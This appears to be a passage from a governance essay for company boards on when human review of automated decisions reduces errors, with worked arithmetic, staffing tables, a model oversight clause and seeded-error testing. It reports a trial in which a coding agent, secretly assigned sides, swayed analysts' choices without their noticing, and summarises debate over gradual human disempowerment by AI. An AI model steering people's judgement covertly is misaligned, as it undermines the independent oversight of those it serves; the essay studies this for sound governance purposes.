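The professionals exercised judgement rather than simply rubber-stamping the AI's recommendations, but they didn't pick out the discriminatory ones. The team's earlier account, from the EU Policy Lab (2024), describes them as largely ignoring the AI. That is consistent with their override rate of 45% if most choices had two possible outcomes, since someone who ignored the advice completely would still agree with it about half the time. Such a rate would look healthy in a report to the board, but in this case it was no evidence that the reviewers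 were preventing discrimination.

### Choices with no wrong answer

Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people had the final say, but a coin flip largely determined what they decided. In the trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to work out whether an advice service had raised productivity at a fictional cooperative's farms, and to recommend expanding or ending the service. Each analyst worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The trial was meant to test whether experts make the important decisions in such work or defer to their agents, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

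The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible options, such as whether to count every farm equally or give large farms more weight. For each choice, and for the recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Its hidden instructions also told it to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

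On the four choices, the analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. Analysts who had already taken the opposite side switched 60% of the time. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Wright's *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (2026) reports that six analysts guessed the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected the coin flips.

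Neither option was wrong, so the 86% is not an error rate. The AI may even have improved the work overall. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The typical time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. Herdagdelen and colleagues had told the agent to take a side. The analysts also knew statistics but not farming, so the cooperative's own managers might have resisted the agent more.

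The agent also showed preferences when the researchers gave it no side to take, making the same five choices in 91% of runs. If ten companies consult the same model and reach the same conclusion, their agreement may therefore amount to only one independent opinion.

The most important result for a board is that the agent's leans on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The agent's lean on the final recommendation itself had an effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Directors who reserve only the final vote could lose control in the same way, because by the time they vote, an agent may already have settled how the board paper defines success.

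### How much reviewers have to catch

When a decision has a right answer, a board can work out whether human review reduces errors. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches an error, and *f* the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct decision. Assume a yes-or-no decision, so overturning an error always corrects it.

Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, two kinds of error remain: the machine's mistakes that the reviewer misses, *e* × (1 − *d*), and the correct decisions that the reviewer spoils, (1 − *e*) × *f*. The total is lower than *e* only if

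*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500 errors. Reviewers who catch 40% of the errors correct 200 of them. If they also overturn 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they introduce 285 new errors. That leaves 585 errors, raising the error rate from 5% to 5.85%. The reviewers are more than thirteen times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, but they still add errors overall because the machine makes nineteen times as many right decisions as wrong ones.

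To do any good, these reviewers would have to overturn fewer than 2.1% of correct decisions, or else catch at least 57% of the errors. The limit gets stricter as the machine improves:

| Machine's error rate | Errors caught per 10,000 decisions, if *d* is 40% | Largest share of correct decisions that reviewers can overturn without adding errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 10% |
| 5% | 200 | 2.1% |
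| 1% | 40 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 0.04% |

A review process that once worked can therefore become harmful after a software upgrade, even if the reviewers haven't changed. If the machine's error rate fell to 1% and reviewers still overturned 3% of its correct decisions, the error rate after review would be nearly 3.6%.

Professionals in the Commission's experiment overrode fair and biased advice equally often. Reviewers who do the same with right and wrong decisions reduce accuracy whenever the machine is right more than half the time. Reviewers who approve everything don't reduce accuracy, but the company pays them for nothing and may wrongly believe it has a safeguard.

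Reviewing fewer cases can work better. Suppose the system can flag 1,000 low-confidence decisions that contain 300 of its 500 errors. If people review only those, still correcting 40% of the errors and spoiling 3% of the correct decisions, they fix 120 errors and introduce 21. The total falls to 401 errors, and people review only a tenth as many decisions.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

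Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If correcting a machine's error does *A* units of good and spoiling a correct decision does *B* units of harm, review is worthwhile when *e* × *d* × *A* exceeds (1 − *e*) × *f* × *B*, leaving aside the reviewers' pay. With the 200 corrections and 285 spoiled decisions above, review is worthwhile only if *A* is more than about 1.4 times *B*.

Suppose the 10,000 decisions are an insurer's refusals to pay for treatment. Each treatment costs $1,000, and a patient who needs one but goes without it suffers $4,000 worth of harm. The 200 corrections then prevent $800,000 worth of harm, while the 285 unnecessary treatments waste $285,000. The physicians therefore do more good than harm, even though they increase the number of errors. But the insurer's accounts will show only the $485,000 cost of 485 extra treatments, so the directors have to decide whether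 to count the patients' losses before they can judge whether review works.

A human final say can also make decisions worse when one kind of mistake does much more harm than another. Drone software that blocks attacks on listed schools and hospitals will sometimes block an attack on a legitimate target. Letting any operator override the software would allow some of those legitimate attacks to go ahead, but it could still be disastrous even if most overrides were right, because a single wrong one may kill children.

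### What makes reviewers better

**Deciding first.** In the farming trial, analysts who had already taken the side opposite the agent's kept to it 40% of the time, while analysts as a whole went against the agent 14% of the time. Those who took a side early may have been more confident anyway, so this doesn't prove that doing so made them less likely to give way to the agent. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the idea on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. In the formula, deciding first can therefore raise *f* along with *d*. It also takes longer, since the reviewer has to do the whole job. It suits decisions where the machine errs fairly often or its mistakes are very serious.

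**People can improve decisions when they have information the machine lacks.** The loan officers who added most to profits had such information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who decided which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault sometimes made their software display the wrong risk score. Staff, who also had the caller's account of what was happening to the child, were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though they couldn't see the fault.

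**Time.** Nobody can examine a medical file in 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's doctors would have had to, but it is harder to show how much an extra minute helps. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an experiment with 199 people that compared ordinary explanations of an AI's advice with designs that slowed people down by making them wait for the advice, ask for it, or decide before seeing it. As a group, the slower designs reduced the number of wrong suggestions people accepted, though not to zero. People gave their worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a manager who relies on staff feedback may remove them.

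**Freedom to disagree.** The EDPS warns that reviewers may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system was right. Permission to override is not enough. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Pilots were allowed to take over, but Boeing had told them little about the software and trained them poorly for it, and two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. The Pennsylvania staff, by contrast, overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval.

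A company should judge its reviewers by whether their overrides were right, not by how many they make. An override target of, say, 5% would push reviewers to overturn correct decisions once they ran out of wrong ones. To measure *d* directly, a company can give reviewers work that it knows contains a mistake. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, where education experts reviewed student work with a deliberately inaccurate mark. The researchers told some experts that a person had given the mark and others that an AI had.

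### Green's critique of oversight policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. It argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, for the reasons the experiments suggest. Green argues that the promise of oversight therefore makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, so an agency adopts a tool it would otherwise have rejected. When the tool does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

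Green would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. Green doesn't conclude that agencies should let the algorithms run alone, and sometimes the right outcome would be to drop the algorithm.

Walter (2023), writing for the German economic research institute ZEW, reaches a similar view of the EU's AI Act, then a proposal. Walter wants tests of human oversight, and argues that nobody should rely on it where the tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases the harm.

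The bird photographs and the Pennsylvania staff show that people can sometimes correct a machine, so Green's claim about what reviewers can do is too broad if it is meant to cover every task. But the demand for evidence beforehand seems right and applies easily to companies. A manager who asks the directors to approve an automated system because "a person checks every decision" should have to show them which errors those people catch and which correct decisions they wrongly overturn. Companies have no equivalent of public approval, although a board could consult the customers or staff the system will affect.

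### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

If tests show that reviewers reduce neither the number of errors nor the total harm from them, the board no longer has its main practical reason for having a person approve each routine case. Other reasons for reserving a decision remain, but most of them are reasons to involve a person at a different point in the process.

Someone still has to be accountable for the system, and people have to settle conflicts of values, such as how many mistaken account freezes a bank will accept. Both are reasons for people to control the system's rules rather than approve each case. Given the results of the farming trial, those people would be wise to write down their own view before asking an AI agent for one.

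Appeals can be justified even on accuracy alone. People who appeal are more likely than others to have suffered a mistake, so *e* is higher among their cases, and they bring evidence that the machine didn't have, which raises *d*. A company could find that appeals improve its decisions even though routine review by the same staff makes them worse.

Some decisions have no measurable error rate. A company may close a factory or merge with a rival once in ten years, and it will never learn what would have happened otherwise. An AI system's success at thousands of loan decisions is weak evidence that it would choose the right merger. The experiments don't show that directors are good at such choices either, but there is no record of results that would justify handing them to an AI system.

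The law may also require a person to be involved regardless of test results, as Article 22 of the GDPR sometimes does. And some people believe that only a human being should judge another, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. A board can reasonably accept that argument, but it should know how many extra mistakes to expect. In the example above, there are 85 in every 10,000 decisions, and the customers affected may not share the board's view.

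## Objections from delay, competition and blame

Even if tests show that a company's reviewers catch more mistakes than they introduce, directors could have good reasons to leave the decision to software. Customers may not want to wait for a review, and a rival may do without one.

### Who pays for a delay

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications for car loans every month. Its software would immediately approve 9,000 of them and refuse 1,000. The board requires a loan officer to confirm every decision, which takes two days, and each applicant spends €15 a day on taxis and buses while waiting. The officers correct 60 wrong refusals a month, and each correction is worth €1,500 to the applicant.

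| | Every applicant waits | Only refused applicants wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | €300,000 | €30,000 |
| Value of the corrected refusals | €90,000 | €90,000 |
| Net effect on applicants | −€210,000 | +€60,000 |

Applicants whom the software would have approved anyway bear €270,000 of the €300,000. The lender's accounts include the officers' salaries but not the applicants' taxi fares, so the directors may never see the larger cost.

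Officers who check approvals might also stop some unaffordable loans. If each such loan does €3,000 of harm, the officers would have to stop 90 a month, or one in every 100 approvals, to justify making everyone wait. Some lenders may have that many bad approvals, but a board should find out whether its own company does before it imposes the delay.

A file that takes two days to decide usually spends much of that time in a queue. Suppose a lender has one officer who can decide 50 files a day, and an average of 49.5 arrive. If files arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(50 − 49.5), or two days, by a standard queueing formula. If the lender raises capacity by a tenth, to 55 files a day, the average falls to 1/(55 − 49.5), or about an hour and a half of an eight-hour day. The officer would then be idle a tenth of the time, and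 a manager looking for savings may well see that as waste.

Delay is therefore a good objection to having a person approve everything, but a weak one to having a person confirm refusals, particularly if the company employs enough reviewers.

### Losing to a company that drops the human step

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, expects politicians to keep promising human oversight of AI and failing to deliver it. He argued in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that competition would leave any government too constrained to keep its promise. A company is even more constrained than a government, because its customers can leave within minutes.

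How much a company can spend on human review and still compete depends on its profit margins. If the car lender reviews only refusals, at €12 each, it spends €12,000 a month, or €1.33 for every loan it grants. If it earns €300 on a typical loan, a rival that drops the reviews increases its profit by less than half a percent. But if a company finances €300 purchases, earns €6 on each and refuses the same share of applicants, the reviews cost it 22% of its profit.

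Reserving rare decisions for people causes little delay in any industry. A manufacturer that closes a plant once in ten years won't lose its market because its directors spent two days choosing which one. The competitive pressure to remove human approvals is much greater at AI developers, where those approvals could eventually take up most of the time needed to produce a new model.

Competition can favour careful review when companies are liable for their mistakes. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts aviation and self-driving cars with social media. When a plane crashes, investigators can usually trace the cause and somebody is liable, so airlines and manufacturers have a commercial reason to prevent crashes. The harm from social media is harder to trace. By the same reasoning, companies will face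 the most competitive pressure to cut back human review where victims can't tell that a mistake has harmed them, such as when software wrongly rejects a job applicant.

The usual reply to the competitive objection is to bind the whole industry with one rule. California's SB 1120, for example, stops the health insurers it covers from undercutting each other by leaving decisions to refuse care on medical grounds to software. Companies generally need a legislature or regulator to make such a rule, because competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves. A rule can also cover foreign companies if it applies based on where the customer lives, as the GDPR often does.

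Even if a law requires every company to have people review certain decisions, companies can still compete by making the review less careful. If the law requires only a doctor's signature, an insurer whose doctors sign in 1.2 seconds has lower costs than one whose doctors read the file. Lawmakers would have to require something harder to fake, such as access to the full file and a limit on each reviewer's caseload.

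A company with thin margins and competitors has a reason to reserve fewer decisions for people and to ask for a rule on the rest that applies to every company in the market. Before accepting this argument from a manager, directors should ask how much it costs per customer to have a person decide, because the amount will often be too small to matter.

### The moral crumple zone

Ben Green warned that when a faulty algorithm does harm, an agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that employee to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

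One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and about a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed to know. The operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also put off repairing a pipe that had been clogging for weeks.

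In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking down. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

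The driver had some control, and watching the road was her job. But Elish argues that people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine when they rarely have to, and that Uber had designed a job that depended on her doing so.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because a software error indicated to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and that investigators had spent months studying the causes before the story became public. A reviewer is more likely to be blamed when the failure is sudden and newsworthy, and when journalists first find an approval with the reviewer's name on it.

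### Whom the public blames

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested how people divide blame in three experiments with 1,153 American participants. In the first, an AI system rejected a job applicant. In the other two, a hospital's AI system classified an emergency patient as non-critical. Some participants read that the patient eventually got medication, and others that the patient died. Depending on the version, the system gave no explanation, cited the person's experience or medical history, or gave a discriminatory reason, such as that the patient was a woman.

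Participants then rated how much blame the system, its developer and its user deserved. A discriminatory reason increased blame mainly for the developer, while the patient's death increased it mainly for the user. Neither changed blame for the system much. A non-discriminatory explanation had no overall effect on blame for anyone, so a company that adds explanations to its system shouldn't expect the public to be more forgiving.

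In the third experiment, participants also rated responsibility for making sure the decision was right, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rating was 4.93 for the user, 4.33 for the developer and 3.27 for the system.

The "user" in these stories was the whole hospital or employer. No nurse or recruiter approved the system's decision, so the experiments don't test whether people would blame an individual reviewer instead. They suggest that a company can't escape blame by saying the software decided. Lima and colleagues think that having people and AI work together could shift blame from designers to users. If so, a hospital that adds a human approval step may take on blame that would otherwise go to its supplier.

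*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that reviewers may also follow a computer's advice because this reduces their own responsibility. The more a hospital punishes individual mistakes, the more its nurses will agree with the software.

### Protecting the public or the board

Suppose the hospital has a nurse approve each patient's priority in fifteen seconds, without seeing the patient. The directors can work out whom this step protects by asking what would change if they abolished it. The step protects urgent patients if some of them would wait longer without it. If the order would barely change, the step protects the board, which can say after a death that a qualified person approved the decision.

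The objection from blame holds for the nurse who has fifteen seconds for each approval. The best reply is to make everyone answerable for what they control. The nurse can answer for reading the notes and acting on an obvious warning sign. An executive should answer for how many patients each nurse has to check, and the supplier for software faults that no nurse could detect. A hospital that can't divide responsibility this way should drop the approval step or give the nurse enough time and information to check properly.

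### Lists that go out of date

A list of reserved decisions reflects what AI did badly when the list was written. Because the list stays the same as AI improves, people end up doing work that AI now does better.

Suppose a landlord with 4,000 flats requires a person to make every decision to start evicting a tenant. Its software used to mistake late housing benefit for unpaid rent, and wrongly recommended eviction in 4% of cases. Since an upgrade, the software makes this mistake in 0.1% of cases, while the landlord's staff make it in 1%. If this mistake was the only reason for the rule, the landlord should now drop it.

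But the directors may have had another reason. They may think that anyone who takes away a family's home should have to explain the decision to the family, and should be able to let them stay. This is a claim about who may legitimately make the decision, so the upgrade doesn't affect it, and even error-free software wouldn't.

Which decisions boards reserve for people on grounds of legitimacy can still change, because people's views change. In 2026 the accounting firm EY surveyed 18,152 people in 23 markets. According to GRC Report, 84% had recently used AI, but only 16% had used a system that could act without human intervention, and 66% called human oversight essential. GRC Report predicts that people will accept more delegation as they get used to it, and less after an automated decision does serious harm.

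Directors can also use legitimacy as an excuse to reserve any familiar job for people. They can check their reasoning by asking whether they would keep the rule if the software were perfect. If not, the rule depends on the software's failures, and the company needs to retest the rule after each upgrade.

### Many sensible delegations

The opposite worry is that a company stops reserving each decision for people for a good reason and ends up reserving too few. In GRC Report's story of the four plants, the planning system began by analysing options, then recommended them and finally chose between them. Successful decisions supported each step.

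Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about whole societies. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and thinking.
2. AI gradually replaces that work and thinking, since it is cheaper or better.
3. Institutions then have less need to serve people, and voting and spending lose some of their influence.
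4. Losses in one area weaken people in the others, as when citizens without economic power find it harder to influence the government.
5. Eventually people can't recover their influence, even though no AI system ever seized power.

Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, compares people in this future to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but most of the new wealth went to others. Owning the shares of an automated economy might not protect people either, if they no longer understood it or made its decisions. Duvenaud admits to having no "slam-dunk story" for why people would lose even a small share of the income.

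Matthew Barnett draws the opposite lesson from the same history in a comment on Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). People don't generally consider the aristocracy's decline a bad thing, and Barnett thinks a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and their descendants could share in a richer society as ordinary citizens. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would have a comparable place in an economy run by AI.

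*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, gives the most detailed criticism. It argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners will still receive the income and can ask truthful AI advisers whether they are about to lose control. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people gain extreme power. For everybody to lose power, the AI would probably have to be misaligned. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a slow problem leaves time to respond.

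Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out resistance. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, as if people would lose their influence without organising against it. In the story of the four plants, the closures provoke local anger, national news coverage and questions from politicians. This reaction might stop the company from letting software choose the next plant to close, but it comes too late to help the workers at the first four.

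These criticisms make the paper's most extreme conclusion look doubtful, but they are less reassuring about companies. Directors and large shareholders are among the people most likely to keep their power while employees and customers lose theirs, so a board could reserve for people every decision that protects its own influence and see nothing wrong.

Responding later also depends on people still knowing how. Elish cites research showing that skills decline when automation takes over. In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board, after the pilots failed to carry out a standard stall recovery. Two of the three pilots had much less experience than the captain and had flown for long periods only in highly automated Airbuses.

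The same could happen at an insurer. Suppose it has 40 claims handlers and automates the work of five of them each year. Each step saves money and lowers the error rate. After eight years, the only person who can judge a difficult appeal is a former handler close to retirement, and nobody younger has ever decided a claim. The insurer could avoid this by keeping a few people deciding ordinary claims, at a small cost each year. But the directors would see the need only if they considered all eight years together, since it wouldn't be apparent from any single year's proposal.

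### When people would rather have a machine

A person in debt may find it easier to ask for lower payments through a form at midnight than to explain the problem to a stranger. Someone who has faced prejudice from officials may also trust software more. If the people affected prefer a machine, a company that insists on a human decision seems to be protecting them against their will.

Research on attitudes gives this objection only limited support. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises studies in which people rejected algorithms in medicine, criminal justice and military settings, even when the algorithm agreed with the human decision. Lima and colleagues review research in which people thought AI decisions less fair than identical human ones in hiring, but not in mechanical tasks such as scheduling shifts. This shows that people accepted a machine for scheduling, but not that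 they preferred one.

Findings about investment decisions conflict. Lima and colleagues cite work in which people preferred a human to make them. GRC Report describes a Hungarian experiment in which people trusted decisions more when a person was involved, except in investing.

How a company describes its system may also matter. In the hiring scenarios in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants supported an algorithm described as fair more than one without that description. This comparison was between algorithms, so it doesn't show that anyone would choose one over a human recruiter.

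When the evidence is this thin, a company does better to let people choose than to guess what they prefer. The car lender could offer applicants either an immediate decision by software or a later one by a loan officer, and still let anyone the software rejects appeal to a person. If the lender relies on the applicant's consent under Article 22 of the GDPR, the applicant must be genuinely free to withhold it.

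If a lender lets applicants choose between software and a loan officer who takes two days, and 80% choose the software, many of them may only be choosing speed. The lender would learn more about whether they prefer software by offering some applicants an officer within the hour. Individual choice also has a limit, because a tenant who agrees to let software decide their own case can't agree on behalf of the neighbours.

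## Writing the reservation and testing that it holds

A lender that wants people to make some of its refusals needs a rule that staff can follow and directors can check. Suppose software makes all of a British online lender's 100,000 loan refusals a year. British law generally allows this if applicants can get a person to intervene, but the directors want people to decide the doubtful cases.

### Finding and sorting the decisions

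Directors should first ask management to list every decision in which the company uses AI or plans to. Some will involve AI built into software the company has bought. The law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* warns that many organisations use AI hiring tools without recognising that these trigger duties under data protection law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, studied more than 30 employers and found they often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026). The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), applies to tools from outside suppliers as well as those a company builds.

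Part of the lender's list might look like this:

| Decision | Software | What happens if no person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a loan | Built by the lender | The applicant gets a refusal |
| Reject a job applicant | Bought | The applicant never reaches a manager |
| Send a late borrower to debt collectors | Planned, in a supplier's next update | The collectors get the borrower's details |
| Choose when to send a payment reminder | Bought | The reminder goes out |

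Two published guides can help boards list their AI systems. *Guía de Consejeros para una IA ética* (de Araluce, Majoral and colleagues, 2025), written for IBM and the Spanish business school Esade, recommends an inventory of every AI system, built or bought, that records its purpose, who is responsible for it and where its data come from. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), written for the Gradient Institute in Australia, recommends a central register of each system's objectives, constraints and performance. But both are lists of systems, and one system can make several decisions. The lender's loan software might also set interest rates, so the list needs a separate line for each decision.

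To sort the list, the directors can ask, as Caetano and colleagues do, what is the worst harm that a single interaction with the system could cause, however unlikely. A badly timed reminder is annoying, but a visit from debt collectors could be disastrous for someone in hospital who has missed two payments. The directors can then mark each decision as one that the law requires a person to make, one that they want a person to make, or one that software may make alone. They should record the last group too, so that everyone knows they considered those decisions.

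### Choosing where a person decides

For each decision they reserve, directors choose whether people will set the rule, decide each case or hear appeals. They should describe that choice accurately to customers. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) reports that, under the ICO's draft, designing a system doesn't count as human involvement in its decisions. A lender whose staff only set the cut-off score therefore can't claim that a person decided each application.

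Caetano and colleagues also suggest letting people dispute a decision before it takes effect. They describe a British motorist who was fined because a camera had mistaken the writing on someone's T-shirt for the car's number plate. The notice included the photographs, so the motorist could phone and have the fine cancelled before paying it. The lender could show applicants the debts and missed payments it had counted, and give them two days to correct mistakes before refusing them. This costs little, but it works only for mistakes an applicant can recognise.

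### Working out how many reviewers it takes

Suppose a careful review takes 12 minutes, and a reviewer has 1,500 working hours a year for cases.

| What people review | Cases a year | Hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal | 100,000 | 20,000 | 14 |
| Borderline refusals | 15,000 | 3,000 | 2 |

If the board reserved every refusal but management hired only three reviewers, the reviewers would have 4,500 hours in total, or 2.7 minutes a case instead of the 12 the directors approved. Directors should see the staffing figure before they vote, and management should base the 12-minute estimate on timing experienced staff with real files.

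Two reviewers can handle the 15,000 borderline cases only if they are never ill and the cases arrive evenly. The lender would be wise to train a third person to step in. Appeals need separate staff, because reviewers shouldn't hear appeals against their own decisions. If 3,000 applicants appeal and each appeal takes half an hour, that is another 1,500 hours of work, or one more full-time employee.

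The rule should also name an executive who is accountable for the arrangement. Caetano and colleagues would normally give the main responsibility for a system's results to whoever has the power to delegate decisions to it. At the lender, that is probably the head of credit.

### A bad clause and a better one

The published guides are vaguer about what the rule should contain. De Araluce and colleagues call clear protocols for human oversight and intervention essential, but they don't specify which decisions need a person, who that person should be or how to test the arrangement. Their guide divides ten areas of work, including strategy, investment and ethics policy, between the board and the executives, but it has no entry for decisions reserved for people. Caetano and colleagues give more practical advice on accountability, audits and suppliers, and they suggest asking whether AI suits a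 task at all. However, their recommendations don't cover how much time a reviewer needs or how to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes.

A company that followed such advice too literally might write:

"All significant AI-assisted credit decisions are subject to appropriate human oversight."

Nobody could show that the lender had broken this rule. A more useful version would be:

1. Only a trained credit reviewer may refuse a personal loan if the applicant's credit record covers less than two years, if two sources disagree about the applicant's identity, income or debts, or if the applicant has asked for a person to decide.
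2. The reviewer sees the whole application, the credit record and the main factors in the score. The reviewer may phone the applicant, and may approve the loan without a manager's permission.
3. A reviewer decides no more than 35 cases a day. Managers may not set targets for agreeing or disagreeing with the software.
4. If nobody has decided a case within two working days, it stays open and the head of credit assigns it to someone.
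5. During a fraud attack, the chief risk officer may let the software refuse applications that match the attack, for up to 48 hours. A reviewer checks each of these refusals within ten working days, and the chief risk officer reports the exception to the board.
6. Anyone the lender refuses may appeal. Someone who took no part in the refusal decides the appeal within five working days.
7. Only the board may change this rule. It reviews the rule every year. It also does so when the lender changes the scoring model, when the number of reserved cases rises by a fifth, or when tests can't rule out that reviewers miss more than half of the errors planted in their work.

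| Problem with the first version | Change | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| "Significant" has no definition | Paragraph 1 lists three kinds of case | A manager can't avoid a review by calling the case minor |
| "AI-assisted" is unclear | The rule covers refusals, whatever software the lender uses | Staff don't have to argue about whether a scorecard is AI |
| "Oversight" might mean watching letters go out | A reviewer makes the refusal | The software can't refuse first and wait for an objection |
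| The reviewer might see only the score | Paragraph 2 lists the evidence and gives power to approve | The reviewer can find something that the software missed |
| There is no limit on workload | Paragraph 3 allows 35 cases, or seven hours at 12 minutes each | At 2.7 minutes each, a manager could assign 155 |
| There is no plan for delays or emergencies | Paragraphs 4 and 5 cover both | A backlog doesn't become a reason to hand the decisions back to software |
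| Anyone might change the practice | Paragraph 7 leaves changes to the board | The rule can't lapse through software updates or unfilled jobs |

The better clause also fits the ICO's draft conditions for meaningful human involvement. Leiu (2026) explains in *Automated decision-making* that these call for a trained reviewer who considers the relevant data while the decision can still change and has the power to change it. The ban on targets follows earlier ICO advice that reviewers should be confident they won't suffer for overriding the system, as Data Protection Report explains in *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

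The clause includes the fraud exception because thousands of false applications in a weekend would overwhelm two reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues give an extreme example from AI development, in which an incident produces 5,000 warnings and staff can review only 50 a week, so clearing them would take almost two years. An emergency exception needs a named person who can start it, an end date and a review afterwards. Without an end date, the lender could still be using the exception a year after the attack.

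The triggers in paragraph 7 have a similar purpose. Like the schedule in Utah's prescribing pilot, they set in advance when human involvement should change, before anyone has a budget to meet or a new product to launch. They can lead the directors to reserve more or fewer cases.

The better clause still misses some people. If a credit agency has attached a stranger's ten-year record to an applicant's file and no other source contradicts it, the software can refuse the loan without human review. Showing applicants the debts the software counted would help with this mistake, and so would the appeal.

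### What the usual figures can hide

Once the rule is in force, the lender will have some figures almost automatically. Each can look healthy when the reviews are poor.

The override rate doesn't show whether reviewers are right to disagree with the software. A second person should re-examine a sample of overrides and a sample of agreements without knowing which are which. It also helps to calculate the rate for each reviewer. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO advised organisations in 2019 to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output.

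Average time per case can hide rushed reviews. If a reviewer spends one minute on each of 90 files and 111 minutes on each of another ten, the average is 12 minutes. The share of cases decided in under two minutes would show the rush. That figure can still mislead, because a file may be open while the reviewer is away, and some applications are simple enough to decide quickly.

Figures on appeals can be just as ambiguous. Suppose appeals fall from 3,000 a year to 1,000 and 30% still succeed. The lender may be making fewer mistakes, or a redesigned letter may have moved the appeal link to the second page. The lender can find out which by calling a sample of people who didn't appeal and reviewing their cases.

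### Planting known errors

A *seeded-error test* directly measures how many mistakes reviewers miss, which none of these figures does. The company slips recommendations it knows are wrong into the reviewers' queue and counts how many they catch.

American airports have long done this. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes Threat Image Projection, a system that adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of passengers' real bags for screeners to spot. Managers check the results every month, and anyone who scores below a secret target has to retrain. The test also helps screeners stay alert and practise recognising things they rarely see. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, uses the results to adjust the pictures. It may replace one that nearly everyone spots, or check whether one that many people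 miss is unrealistically hard.

American clinical laboratories face a similar requirement. According to Pistillo and colleagues, they must process samples whose results the testers know but don't disclose, alongside samples from real patients, or face sanctions. Because a laboratory has to process the whole sample, a wrong result can reveal faulty equipment or procedures as well as a careless technician.

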